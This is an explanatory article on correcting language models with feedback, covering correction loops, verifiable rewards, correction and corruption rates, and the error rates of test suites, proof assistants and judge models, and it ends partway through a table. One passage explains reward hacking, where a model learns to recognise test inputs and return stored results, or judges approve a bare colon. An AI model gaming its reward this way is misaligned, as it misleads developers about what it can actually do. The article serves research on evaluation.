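# Correcting Language Models with Feedback, Including Noisy and Self-Generated Feedback

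## What it takes to correct a language model with feedback

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, sometimes produce wrong answers. Correcting a model with feedback means using information about the quality of its answers to get better ones. This feedback can range from the single word "wrong" to a page of comments, and it can come from software, a person, another model, or the same model reviewing its own work. Sometimes the model receives the feedback and tries again, and sometimes engineers train the model on it so that later answers improve as well.

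Both practices are now routine. A coding assistant runs the program it has written, reads the error and revises. Current reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, got much of their skill from training on automatically checked answers. But every source of feedback is sometimes wrong. Test suites pass broken programs, people approve of wrong answers that sound right, and a model that reviews its own correct answer can replace it with a wrong one.

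### The loop and its parts

Suppose someone asks a model for a Python function that returns the median of a list of numbers, and the model writes this:

```python
def median(values):
    ordered = sorted(values)
    return ordered[len(ordered) // 2]
```

A model's function for computing a median sorts the list and returns the middle item, which works for lists of odd length. The test suite (a set of small programs that call the function and compare its results with the expected ones) also includes a list of four numbers. The function fails that test because the median of an even-length list is the average of the two middle numbers. The test prints a message saying that `median([4, 1, 3, 2])` returned 3 when 2.5 was expected. The software around the model adds this message to the prompt, below the original request and the failed code, and calls the model again. The second version averages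 the two middle numbers when the length is even, so all the tests pass and the process stops.

Most correction loops have the same parts. A model answers, a *checker* (here the test suite) judges the answer, the model receives the judgement as *feedback* and writes a *revision*, and a *stopping rule* ends the process. Many papers call the checker a "verifier". *Automatically Correcting Large Language Models* (Pan, Saxon and colleagues, 2023), an early survey, compares this arrangement to a visit to the doctor, where the answering model is the patient, a critic makes the diagnosis and a reviser supplies the treatment. One model can fill all three roles. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) notes that some systems skip the diagnosis and ask straight away for a better answer.

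The stopping rule deserves more attention than it usually gets, because a model that decides when it has finished is checking its own work. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) formally states a common rule, which is to stop at the first answer the checker accepts or after a fixed number of revisions (eight in that paper). Ray and Goyal (2026), in *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop*, don't let the model decide when to stop. Ordinary code counts the calls, and only an external check can accept an answer.

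Feedback also varies in how much information it contains. *Seq@K* (Yen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares a bare verdict of failure, the checker's raw output, and a critique written by a language model. The message in the median example was raw output, and it gave the input, the wrong result and the right one. Given only "failed", the model would have had to guess which lists cause the error, which is easy for a median function but hard for a program of ten thousand lines.

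### Changing one answer or changing the model

In the example, the feedback went into the prompt, so it changed one answer but not the model's parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour). Someone who asks the same model for a median function in a fresh conversation may well get the same bug. Training on feedback changes the parameters, so it also affects answers to questions that nobody has asked yet.

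Pan and colleagues point out that training a model on feedback requires access to its parameters, which companies often keep private, and feedback in a form that the training procedure can optimise, typically a number. Feedback in the prompt requires neither and can be a paragraph of plain English. A middle option is to have a checker score partial answers and guide the model while it is still generating.

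*Reinforcement learning* is a family of training methods that use trial and error to increase a number called the *reward*. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) explains the idea with a thermostat that earns a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target temperature, and 0 otherwise. At first the thermostat switches the heater on and off at random. Switching the heater on in a cold room tends to bring reward, so training makes that choice more likely. Over many trials, the thermostat learns a sensible rule that nobody wrote down.

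With a language model, the prompt takes the place of the room temperature and a whole answer takes the place of the switch. The reward usually arrives once, when the answer is complete. Lambert describes the training of reasoning models as a short cycle: sample several answers to each of many questions, adjust the parameters towards the correct ones, and repeat. On the median task, the model might write eight programs, of which three pass the tests. Those three earn 1 and the other five earn 0, and the adjustment makes programs like the three a little more probable. If all eight pass or all eight fail, the rewards are identical and the model learns nothing from the question. The improvement carries over to questions that were not in the training set, which is surprising for such a crude procedure.

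Human preference is the older source of reward. No program can score the tone of a condolence letter, but most people can say which of two letters they prefer. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues trained game-playing systems on such comparisons, and in 2022 OpenAI's InstructGPT established the standard method for language models, which ChatGPT then made famous. Engineers first train a model to follow instructions. They then collect people's choices between pairs of answers and train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict those choices. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to adjust the first model so that its answers score higher with the second. The reward model only approximates people's preferences, and Lambert warns that training hard enough against it will raise the score without improving the answers.

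The newer source of feedback is an automatic check. The Allen Institute for AI's report *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for a procedure that replaces the reward model with a checking function. For a maths problem, the function extracts the final answer, compares it with the answer key, and gives a fixed reward if they match and nothing otherwise. The Chinese company DeepSeek popularised the approach with its R1 model in January 2025, and today's reasoning models use it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists other rewards of this kind, including passed unit tests, proof checkers and simulator scores.

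"Verifiable" means only that a program can check an answer, and the program's verdict can be wrong. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) observe that the usual training method amplifies whatever the checker accepts, including wrong answers.

### Where feedback comes from

The most important property of a feedback source is the information it has that the model lacked when it answered. Yen and colleagues found that, on one set of tasks, critiques led to the repair of about twice as many failed requirements when the model writing them could see the grading criteria. Critiques written without the criteria did no better than fresh attempts with no feedback.

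Programs can provide feedback by running or checking a model's work. The model could only predict what its median function would return for a list of four numbers, but running the function showed the actual result. In mathematics, a proof assistant such as Lean checks every step of a formal proof. This verifies that the proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement captures the intended problem.

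A reference answer is about the most informative source of feedback because it contains the result itself, but it exists mainly in training sets and benchmarks, where somebody has already solved the problem. Kamoi and colleagues call correction loops unrealistic if they rely on a reference answer at the time of answering, since a user who had the answer would not need the model.

Retrieved documents, from a web search or a company's files, supply facts that the model never learned or recalls unreliably. They help more with factual errors, such as a wrong date, than with errors in reasoning. When a model searches only while revising, some of the apparent benefit of correction comes from the search, which it could have done before its first answer.

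People know what they wanted from a model, including what they forgot to put in the request. But their feedback is slow and expensive, as Ryo Kamoi says in *Self-Correction in Large Language Models* in Communications of the ACM, and this is much of the reason for automating feedback.

Another language model is the hardest source of feedback to classify. A *judge model*, meaning a language model used to check answers, may be stronger than the answering model or have learned things it did not. It may also share the answering model's blind spots. One study in Gupta and Joshi's survey found that nine leading judge models, voting together, were worth about two independent votes.

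The last source of feedback is the model itself. In *self-critique*, the model comments on its own answer without outside information, and early methods such as Self-Refine (2023) were built around loops of self-critique. This could help because spotting an error can be easier than avoiding it, much as checking a solution to an equation by substitution is easier than solving the equation. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) ask why a model that can find the right answer did not give it the first time. Asking the model to review its answer adds no knowledge about the problem, and the extra words in the prompt may lead it to abandon a correct answer. Feedback from all the other sources is called *outside feedback* because it draws on something beyond the model being corrected.

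### Right and wrong verdicts

A checker that only accepts or rejects can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways.

| | Checker accepts | Checker rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer is right** | True positive | False negative |
| **Answer is wrong** | False positive | True negative |

The median function can illustrate both mistakes. Suppose the request also asked for `None` when the list is empty, but no test tries an empty list. If the revised function crashes on an empty list, it still passes the suite, which is a *false positive*. A different checker might compare printed text. For the list `[1, 3]`, the function prints `2.0` but the answer key has `2`, so the checker rejects a correct program, which is a *false negative*. The table also depends on a shared definition of "right". If a checker accepts a maths solution that reaches the correct number through faulty steps, that verdict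 is correct if only the number counts, but a false positive if the designer cared about the reasoning.

Two rates describe a checker of this kind. The *true positive rate* (TPR) is the share of right answers that it accepts, and the *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. For example, a test suite might have a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 25%. (The difference between the two, 0.70 here, is called J in the theory of training.) If a model gets 60 programs out of 100 right, the suite accepts 57 right programs and 10 wrong ones, so about one in seven accepted programs is broken. If a weaker model gets only 20 right, the same suite accepts 19 right programs and 20 wrong ones, so more than half of the accepted programs are broken.

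False positives and false negatives also cause different problems. In a loop that stops at the first accepted answer, a false positive ends the loop too early and the user gets a wrong answer, while a false negative leads to an unnecessary repair of a right one. In training, a false positive rewards a wrong answer, and a false negative withholds the reward from a right one.

### How a loop fails

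When a loop fails to improve a model's answers, there are three places to look.

One requirement is a checker that catches the model's errors. If the checker misses an error, the model gets no feedback about it, and a better model or more attempts will not help. In a small example from Ray and Goyal, a program passed the only test available to the loop, so the loop ended after one call without attempting a repair, even though the program failed a hidden test.

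A model can also fail to use correct feedback. Jiang and colleagues gave 19 models accurate reports of every remaining fault in a text, and average success after eight revisions ranged from 17% to nearly 100% across models. Some revisions ignore the feedback, and others fix the fault but break something that had worked before. Feedback can even make small models perform worse. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) reports that they became more likely to repeat a failed command when the transcript included the command and its error message, mostly because the command was there to copy. A better checker would not fix these failures, which require a different model or a different way of presenting the feedback.

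The third failure arises during training. A model that trains for long enough on the median tests could learn to recognise the test lists and return the stored results, earning the full reward without computing any medians. This is *reward hacking*, in which the reward goes up by means that do not achieve what it was meant to measure. Meanwhile, the *true reward*, the score that an error-free checker would give, stalls or falls. Reward hacking can happen without ill will on the model's part if some feature of an answer triggers a false positive and the model produces that feature often enough for training to reinforce it. Such errors are *exploitable*. For example, Gupta and Joshi mention judge models that approve a response consisting only of a colon, which is very easy to produce. The errors of a flaky test that occasionally passes a wrong program by chance are instead *random*. The model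 cannot learn to exploit them, so they mostly just slow learning.

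## Measuring whether a correction step helps

A revision step can change right answers as well as wrong ones. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right, revises all its answers, and then has 82 right. The revision may have corrected two answers and left the rest alone, or it may have corrected fifteen and made thirteen right answers wrong. Accuracy is the same in both cases, but the second kind of step would substantially lower the accuracy of a model with fewer errors to correct.

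### Counting corrections and corruptions

*Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) separates the two effects with a *paired audit*. An experimenter scores each answer before and after revision by the same rule, then sorts the questions into four groups.

| | Right after revision | Wrong after revision |
|---|---|---|
| **Right before** | Kept | Corrupted |
| **Wrong before** | Corrected | Still wrong |

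The *correction rate*, c, is the fraction of initially wrong answers that are right after the correction step. The *corruption rate*, γ, is the fraction of initially right answers that are wrong after it. Any rule that marks answers right or wrong can be used, such as matching a reference answer or passing a test suite, as long as it scores the answer itself both before and after the step. A judge model's verdict on the first answer can't serve as the second score, because it measures the judge rather than the revised answer.

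Let p be the accuracy before revision, written as a fraction. Wrong answers make up 1 − p of the total, and a fraction c of them become right. Right answers make up p of the total, and a fraction γ of them become wrong. So:

change in accuracy = (1 − p)c − pγ

This is bookkeeping, and it holds exactly for whatever questions the experimenter counted. The change is positive when (1 − p)c is larger than pγ, which rearranges to:

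p < c / (c + γ)

Above that accuracy, revision does more harm than good.

A step that corrects 30% of wrong answers (c = 0.30) and spoils 5% of right ones (γ = 0.05) breaks even at an accuracy of 0.30/0.35, or 85.7%. For every 100 answers from a model at 80% accuracy, the step corrects an average of 6 of the 20 wrong answers and spoils 4 of the 80 right ones, raising accuracy to 82%. For a model at 95%, it corrects an average of 1.5 of the 5 wrong answers and spoils 4.75 of the 95 right ones, lowering accuracy to 91.75%. Reitich points out that the requirement tightens quickly as accuracy rises, since c must exceed three times γ at 75% accuracy and nineteen times γ at 95%. At 95%, a step that spoils more than one in nineteen right answers cannot help, even if it corrects every wrong one.

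A count of corrections (wrong answers turned right) means little without a count of corruptions (right answers turned wrong). Most models answer with some randomness, so asking the same questions again from scratch produces some corrections and, on average, equally many corruptions. An experimenter who reruns only the failed questions sees only the corrections. Readers usually can't work out the two counts from published accuracies. When Huang and colleagues had GPT-4 review its answers to 200 maths problems, the number of right answers fell from 191 to 183. Reitich calculated that this could mean anything from 8 corruptions and no corrections to 17 corruptions and 9 corrections.

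Many loops revise only the answers that a checker rejects. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) describes each rate in such loops as a product of two others. A wrong answer becomes right only if the checker flags it and the revision succeeds, while a right answer becomes wrong only if the checker flags it by mistake and the revision breaks it. Suppose a checker flags 60% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, and the model repairs half of the wrong answers it revises and breaks half of the right ones. Then c = 0.30 and γ = 0.05, as in the example. Better detection therefore sometimes achieves nothing. If fixing an error requires an obscure fact that the model never learned and the feedback doesn't supply, the chance of repair is near zero however reliably the checker finds the mistake.

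### Revising more than once

Liu and Meng (2026), in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, describe repeated revision with a two-state Markov model. Each answer is either right or wrong. In every round a wrong answer becomes right with probability c, a right answer becomes wrong with probability γ, and nothing else about the answer or its history matters. If accuracy is now p, then after the next round it is:

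p(1 − γ) + (1 − p)c

Accuracy stops changing when corrections and corruptions balance, which happens at the break-even accuracy, c/(c + γ). Each round multiplies the distance from this point by 1 − c − γ, which is 0.65 in the example, so both models' accuracies approach 85.7%.

| Rounds of revision | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model starting at 80% | 80.0% | 82.0% | 83.3% | 84.1% | 85.1% | 85.6% |
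| Model starting at 95% | 95.0% | 91.8% | 89.6% | 88.3% | 86.8% | 85.8% |

Starting accuracy has no effect on the limit, so enough rounds would erase the better model's advantage. Individual answers also keep changing after the average has settled. At 85.7% accuracy, each further round repairs about 4.3 answers per hundred and spoils another 4.3, so whether a given user gets a right answer depends partly on when the loop stops. *CyberCorrect* (2026), which borrows from control theory and calls corruption "overshoot", proposes reporting rates of convergence, overshoot and oscillation alongside final accuracy.

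*Confidence v.s. Critique* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured these rates for eleven models using the simplest kind of revision, asking the question again after the model has answered. The paper calls c the "critique score" and 1 − γ the "confidence level". The table below shows the results for five of the models on GSM8K, a benchmark of school maths problems. The last column follows from c and γ.

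| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | c | γ | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 71.0% | 78.1% | 44.9% | 8.3% | 84% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 81.3% | 84.0% | 33.8% | 4.4% | 88% |
| DeepSeek-67B | 82.4% | 82.3% | 3.7% | 0.9% | 80% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 93.6% | 92.1% | 23.9% | 3.2% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 95.7% | 95.9% | 7.5% | 0.1% | 99% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo have the same break-even point, an initial accuracy of 88%. GPT-3.5 Turbo started below it and gained from revision, while GPT-4 Turbo started above it and lost accuracy, so the difference in their results doesn't mean that GPT-3.5 Turbo is better at correcting itself. A strong model can avoid losses by leaving nearly every right answer alone, as Qwen2.5-72B did, but then it gains very little.

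Liu and Meng found much the same with newer models on three reasoning benchmarks. With repeated revision, o3-mini gained 3.4 percentage points, Claude Opus 4.6 gained 0.6 and o4-mini stayed level, while GPT-5 was among the models that lost accuracy. A corruption rate of 0.5% separated the models that lost accuracy from those that didn't. The threshold is this low because strong models leave few errors to repair, and it doesn't apply to all models, since Llama3-8B gained seven points with a corruption rate of 8.3%. In the same study, prompting GPT-4o-mini to verify its answer first cut its corruption rate from 2% to 0% and turned a loss of 6.2 points into a gain of 0.2. A 2% corruption rate can remove at most two points per round, so the original loss must have built up over several rounds.

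### Why constant rates are an assumption

The limit c/(c + γ) depends on both rates staying the same from round to round. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derived the limit before Liu and Meng and tested this assumption in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*. They measured the rates in a single round, used them to predict accuracy over five rounds, and found a close match on Llama3-8B and other models. When they artificially set the starting accuracy to values from 0% to 100%, the model converged to the same final accuracy each time. In these tests the model saw only the question and its latest answer, with no outside feedback, which is about the most favourable setting for the assumption.

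We can expect c to fall from round to round because the answers that remain are harder to repair. If 50 of 100 wrong answers have a 60% chance of repair in each round and the other 50 have no chance, the first round repairs 30, so c is 30%. That leaves 20 repairable answers among 70 wrong ones, and the second round repairs 12 of them, so c is 17%. In the third round c is about 8%. The model's chance of repairing each answer is the same throughout.

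Program repair shows a similar pattern. *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures* (2026) tracked GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 through up to ten repair attempts. A failed program was 36 times as likely to recover if one of the model's other first attempts at the same task had passed. The first repair attempt produced 53% of the total gain, and in about 38% of the cases that never recovered, the model reproduced the same wrong program ten times. A constant c would predict slow improvement in these cases, but they did not improve at all.

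How quickly the gains from repeated correction run out depends on the model and the type of error. *Measuring and mitigating debugging effectiveness decay in code language models* (Adnan and Kuhn) found that most models lose 60–80% of their debugging ability within two or three attempts. *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* (2026) found that the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini kept improving from round to round, while other models levelled off early. Models quickly fixed syntax errors and crashes, but errors in the logic or the algorithm tended to remain.

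This might also explain an odd result in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2025). GPT-3.5, at 66% accuracy, corrected 26.8% of its errors, while a DeepSeek model at 94% corrected only 16.7%. Calculation slips, which are easier to catch on a second look than a problem set up wrongly, made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors and 22% of DeepSeek's. GPT-3.5 also kept improving through the third round, while the DeepSeek model stopped improving after the first. Li proposes that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors. That seems plausible, though the DeepSeek model made few errors from which to estimate its correction rate.

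The corruption rate can also change across rounds. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) reports that when a model decides for itself which answers need more work, it becomes less and less able to recognise the right answers still in the loop. Revision still fixed more answers than it broke overall in that experiment. But a falling c and a rising γ both lower the break-even point, so a helpful first round is only weak evidence that a fifth is worth running.

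### How the rates change with the step and the questions

Reitich's experiments show how much a correction rate depends on the rest of the setup as well as on the model. In the first experiment, one model wrote worked solutions to 500 arithmetic problems, and a second model solved the same problems with those solutions in its prompt. The score before the correction step was the second model's accuracy without them.

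| | Mistral's solutions given to Llama 3.2 | Llama 3.2's solutions given to Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers corrected | 32 of 81 | 263 of 327 |
| Right answers corrupted | 114 of 419 | 10 of 173 |
| Accuracy | 0.838 to 0.674 | 0.346 to 0.852 |

Help from Mistral, the weaker model, lowered Llama's score even though it led Llama to correct 40% of its errors. The score fell because Llama had few errors to correct and abandoned 27% of its right answers. In the other direction, help from Llama raised Mistral's score by 50 points to 0.852. Llama alone scored 0.838, so someone with access to both models could have had nearly all of that gain by using Llama from the start.

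Extra information can also do harm when a model revises its own work. Reitich had Llama 3.2 write programs for 960 small Python tasks, kept the 357 programs that passed their tests, and asked the model to revise them. Revision alone broke 28. When the prompt also contained a helper text written by Mistral, revision broke 100. The tasks, starting programs, instructions and tests were the same in both runs, so the helper text accounts for the difference. Because every program passed at the start, the experiment can't show whether the same text would have fixed enough failing programs to make up for the ones it broke.

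The order in which a judge sees the answers also affects these estimates. In another test, Qwen 2.5 chose among four answers that Llama 3.2 had written to each of 200 maths problems, with the first answer counting as the one "before" the step. Shuffling the answers raised the estimated c from about 26% to 35% and γ from about 2% to 8%. The judge had largely been picking whichever answer came first, which in the original order kept right first answers from being replaced. Accuracy fell only from 79.5% to 77.0%, a difference of five questions, which by itself could be chance.

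The wording of the revision prompt has similar effects. Yang and colleagues, again using Llama3-8B, tried one prompt that stressed confidence and another that stressed finding faults. Compared with plain re-asking, the fault-finding prompt raised c from 29% to 49%, averaged over three benchmarks, but also raised γ from 9% to 32%. The confidence prompt lowered both rates. No prompt they tried improved both.

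Rates measured on one mix of questions may fail to predict results on another. Reitich sorted arithmetic problems by depth, meaning how many layers of operations they nest, and used the rates from two batches of problems to predict accuracy on a third. For Mistral working with Llama's solutions, a single pair of rates gave an average error of 0.8 percentage points when the third batch had the same mix of depths. When the test problems all had the same depth, the average error rose to 7.1 points. Using separate rates for each depth cut it to 3.8 points. The single pair had done well on the original mix partly because its errors at different depths cancelled out.

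Chaining different steps shows the same weakness. Reitich added a second step, in which Qwen 2.5 checked Mistral's answers and replaced those it judged wrong, and predicted the final accuracy from rates measured separately for each step. The prediction was too high by 12 points for small systems of equations and 11 points for the deepest arithmetic. Using separate rates for each type of problem reduced the errors to about 2 and 6 points.

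Questions that revision helps are harder to identify when nobody has labelled their difficulty. On GSM8K, question length and similar surface features barely distinguished them from the rest. Measured rates can still support a cruder decision, whether to use the correction step at all, and this is often the decision that matters. For Llama 3.2 working with Mistral's solutions, rates from two batches predicted a loss at every depth in the third, and skipping the step kept average accuracy at 84.9% instead of 64.9%.

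### Comparisons that flatter correction

Even if an experimenter counts everything correctly, the experiment's design can make the result misleading. Kamoi and colleagues reviewed the early literature on self-correction and found several designs that exaggerate its benefits.

The most serious mistake is to give the correction loop access to the right answer. In some experiments, the software compares each answer with the answer key and asks for a revision only if they differ. Right answers are never revised, so γ is zero and the limit c/(c + γ) is 100% for any c above zero. With c = 0.30, a model that starts at 80% would reach 96.6% after five rounds, compared with 85.1% in the earlier example. Even a program that guessed at random among four options would raise a multiple-choice score from 60% to about 90% in five rounds, because the software would keep every lucky guess.

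*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), an influential method, has a model write a note on why its last attempt failed and read the note before trying again. On HotpotQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, the software compared each answer with the known one and retried only the failures, until a question had failed three times in a row. The reported improvement of 20 points on these questions therefore depends on information that no user would have. On ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks, restarts were triggered either by a hand-written rule (the agent was repeating itself or had taken more than 30 actions) or by a model's own judgement. On programming tasks, the model relied on tests it had written itself. The reported results of 130 out of 134 household tasks and 91% on the programming benchmark HumanEval therefore don't depend on an answer key.

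The criticism doesn't apply to one comparison in the HotpotQA experiment. Some loops showed the model its previous attempt without a written note, but still used the answer key. Adding the note raised the score by 8 points, and the key can't explain this gain because the loops used it with or without the note.

A second way to exaggerate the benefit is to start from a poor first answer. Kamoi and colleagues found that some Self-Refine experiments gave the model faulty instructions or examples, including mislabeled ones, for its first answer but proper instructions for the revision. In their 2022 work on harmful responses, Bai and colleagues asked the model for harmlessness only at the revision stage. In both cases, better instructions in the first prompt would have produced part of the improvement.

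The third problem is unequal computation. A loop that answers, critiques, revises, critiques and revises again calls the model five times, so comparing it with a single answer attributes the benefit of four extra calls to the correction method. A fairer baseline draws five independent answers and takes the most common one, which is called *self-consistency*. Another draws several answers and has a checker pick the best. Kamoi and colleagues distinguish whether a model can correct itself from whether correction is worth using. Comparing the revised answer with a well-prompted first answer tests the former, but the latter requires a comparison at equal computation. Many of the studies they reviewed made the first comparison but drew conclusions about whether correction is worth using.

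Their checklist also applies to negative results. A study that finds no benefit from correction should have used a strong revision prompt, and it should report whether it withheld tools, such as a search engine or a code interpreter, that real users would have.

### A short test protocol

1. Choose questions that resemble the intended use, and fix one scoring rule for answers before and after revision. Keep the answer key out of the loop, both as feedback and as a reason to stop. If users will have a test suite, the loop may use it, but score the final programs with separate tests.
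2. Give the first prompt the same instructions, examples and tools as the revision prompt, wherever the first answer could benefit from them.
3. Record the score of every answer after every round. Report the four counts along with c, γ and the starting accuracy, and calculate the rates separately for each round.
4. Check that there are enough errors to measure. Two hundred questions at 95% accuracy contain only ten wrong answers, and a correction rate of 30% estimated from ten answers is uncertain by nearly 30 points either way. To test the net effect, compare corrections with corruptions using McNemar's test, which asks whether the changed answers split more unevenly than coin flips would. A split of 30 to 20 could easily be luck.
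5. Calculate the rates for each type or difficulty of question, then weight them by the mix expected in use.
6. Run a majority vote over independent answers on the same questions, with the same total computation. Count tokens (the word fragments that models process) as well as calls, because revision prompts carry the earlier answers and feedback and are therefore longer.
7. Use the step only where it gains accuracy on questions that played no part in choosing the prompt or the number of rounds, and where the gain justifies the cost. Measure again after any change to the model, the prompt or the feedback.

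## Choosing a source of feedback and measuring its errors

When a loop revises only the answers its checker rejects, the correction rate c can't exceed 1 − FPR and the corruption rate γ can't exceed 1 − TPR. Someone who knows a checker's two error rates can therefore sometimes rule it out before building the loop.

### What each kind of checker gets wrong

Gupta and Joshi collected error rates for the checkers that engineers use to train reasoning models. The table gives one example for each main type.

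| Checker | What it tests | Usual mistake | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-matching rule | Whether the final answer equals the one in the answer key | Rejects right answers | On the maths benchmark MATH-500, a rule rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones |
| Test suite | Whether a program gives the expected results on chosen inputs | Accepts wrong programs | An attacker found a wrong repair that passed the tests on 28.5% of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs |
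| Proof assistant | Whether each step of a formal proof follows | Accepts a valid proof of the wrong statement | When software translated answers into formal statements and then proved them, 15.5% of the accepted answers were wrong |
| Judge model | Whether a language model classifies the answer as right | Accepts wrong answers | On MATH-500, a judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones |

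Wrong answers seldom match an answer key, but a rule-based checker can reject a right answer because it extracts the wrong piece of text or fails to recognise an equivalent form. In the studies that Gupta and Joshi surveyed, such checkers accepted on average 86–93% of right answers in maths and only 35–58% in general science. In one audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5% were right, and most of those used an unexpected language, format or notation. Common maths checkers accepted between 54% and 95% of the same correct rewrites of the reference answer, depending on which of four configurations was used. One checker also made the opposite error, accepting any answer that was off by one when the reference was 10,000 or more, so it would accept 12,346 for 12,345.

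Since false rejections are the main problem, some systems have a small judge model recheck only the answers the rule rejected. This recovers right answers with little compute, but it also accepts wrong answers that the judge mistakes for right ones. It doesn't help with a mistake in the answer key, which makes the rule reject the right answer and accept a wrong one. Gupta and Joshi cite wrong reference solutions for 11% of the problems in HumanEval and annotation errors in 62% of a sample of database-query tasks.

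A test suite misses any bug that its inputs don't trigger. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, give the example of a function that should return the positive numbers in a list. One model's version also cut off everything after the decimal point, but it passed the original HumanEval tests because they used only whole numbers. Expanding those tests 80-fold lowered models' pass rates by up to 19–29%. Extra tests can also be wrong. On MBPP, another set of short Python tasks, extended tests rejected some programs that had passed the original tests, but inspection confirmed errors in only about half of those programs. Tests written by language models often reject correct code too. In one study of code repair, 62% of them wrongly rejected the reference repair.

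When a proof assistant provides the feedback, the mistakes are nearly always in the formal statement, so users still have to read it. For example, Lean will accept a proof of any claim about all even primes above ten, because no such primes exist and the claim is vacuously true. An audit of five Lean benchmarks reported 4,833 defects, including vacuous statements like this one and statements that could not be proved.

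Judge models usually accept too many answers, but one maths reward model, AceMath-7B-RM, accepted only 2% of wrong answers and rejected 39% of right ones. Judges can also reject more right answers when problems are harder. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models judge one another's answers without a reference answer. The judges tended to solve the problem themselves and compare results. On hard problems their own solutions were often wrong, which led them to reject right answers. Gupta and Joshi report a false rejection rate in this study of 49% on the hardest quarter of the problems and 0.6% on the easiest quarter.

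Switching to a more capable judge has limited value on hard problems, where it would matter most. Zhou and colleagues scored judges by *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected. Guessing scores 0.5. On medium-difficulty problems, balanced accuracy rose steadily with the judge's own ability to solve them, but on hard maths problems it levelled off at about 0.65.

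### What to show a judge model

A judge can't detect that an answer contradicts a document it hasn't seen. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes an assistant that retrieved three passages about the cost of adding a second floor to a house, then answered that it couldn't determine the cost from them. A judge that saw only this careful-sounding answer found no error in three runs. When the judge also saw the passages, it found that one gave a range of $100–$300 per square foot.

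On a benchmark for checking whether claims agree with a source text, access to that text mattered more than the choice of judge. Three judges whose prices differed more than tenfold had balanced accuracies of 0.565–0.587 without the source and 0.775–0.795 with it. The most relevant 11% of the source was enough to find 98% as many errors as the full text.

On news summaries, adding a correct reference summary beside the original article removed most of the precision gained from the article, perhaps because a good summary can differ from the reference in many ways. A reference did help on questions with a single right answer. Kumar and colleagues also tried a small entailment model, which only tests whether a statement follows from a text. It found about as many errors as the language model with the source (92.7% against 91.5%) and raised a quarter fewer false alarms. However, it performed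 close to chance on summaries, which paraphrase their source heavily.

When a judge has to choose among several answers, it helps to show it two at a time. Scores given in separate calls have no common scale, so a 7 in one call may mean the same as an 8 in another. *V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026) had models rate their own answers in pairs, gave more weight to clear wins, and then matched answers with similar scores, as in a Swiss chess tournament. On coding and maths benchmarks, this raised the accuracy of the chosen answer by up to 10% compared with scoring each answer alone. However, the method still selects an answer when all of them are wrong.

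### Sampling until the checker accepts

A checker is useful even without revision, since a loop can simply draw fresh answers until the checker accepts one. Let p be the probability that a single answer is right. On each draw, the checker accepts a right answer with probability p·TPR and a wrong one with probability (1 − p)·FPR. The share of accepted answers that are right is therefore:

p·TPR / (p·TPR + (1 − p)·FPR)

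The number of draws doesn't appear in the formula, so more draws don't make an accepted answer more likely to be right. They only make it more likely that the loop ends with one.

Suppose a model is right 10% of the time and the checker's TPR is 0.9. With an FPR of 0.2, the checker accepts 90 right answers and 180 wrong ones per 1,000 draws, so 33% of accepted answers are right. With an FPR of 0.01, it accepts 90 right answers and 9 wrong ones, so 91% of accepted answers are right, but each accepted answer takes about ten draws instead of four. Raising the TPR to 1 while leaving the FPR at 0.2 would increase the share of accepted answers that are right only from 33% to 36%.

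The ratio of TPR to FPR matters most here because a checker's acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is right by this ratio. With a strict checker that has a TPR of 0.45 and an FPR of 0.01, 83% of accepted answers are right, compared with 33% for the checker with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.2, even though the strict checker has a lower J (0.44 against 0.70). J matters more in training.

*Test-Time Self-Play* (2026) tests how good a checker needs to be by running the same method with artificial checkers that reject about 25%, 50% or 75% of wrong programs. For a model that is right 10% of the time, the formula gives 13%, 18% and 31% right programs among those accepted, even if the checkers accept every right program. More than two thirds of the programs accepted by the strictest checker would therefore still be wrong.

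The formula assumes that p is the same for every task. In reality some tasks are easy and others hard, which makes repeated sampling look worse. Stroebl and colleagues give a simple model with values they measured for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. On easy tasks, 58% of the total, the model is right 87% of the time. On hard tasks it is right 13% of the time. The tests accept every right program and 25% of wrong ones. The loop usually finishes the easy tasks at once, so later attempts go mostly to the hard ones:

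| Attempt | Tasks still unfinished | Hard tasks among them | Accepted programs that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 42% | 84% |
| 2 | 33% | 83% | 58% |
| 3 | 18% | 97% | 42% |
| 4 | 12% | nearly 100% | 38% |

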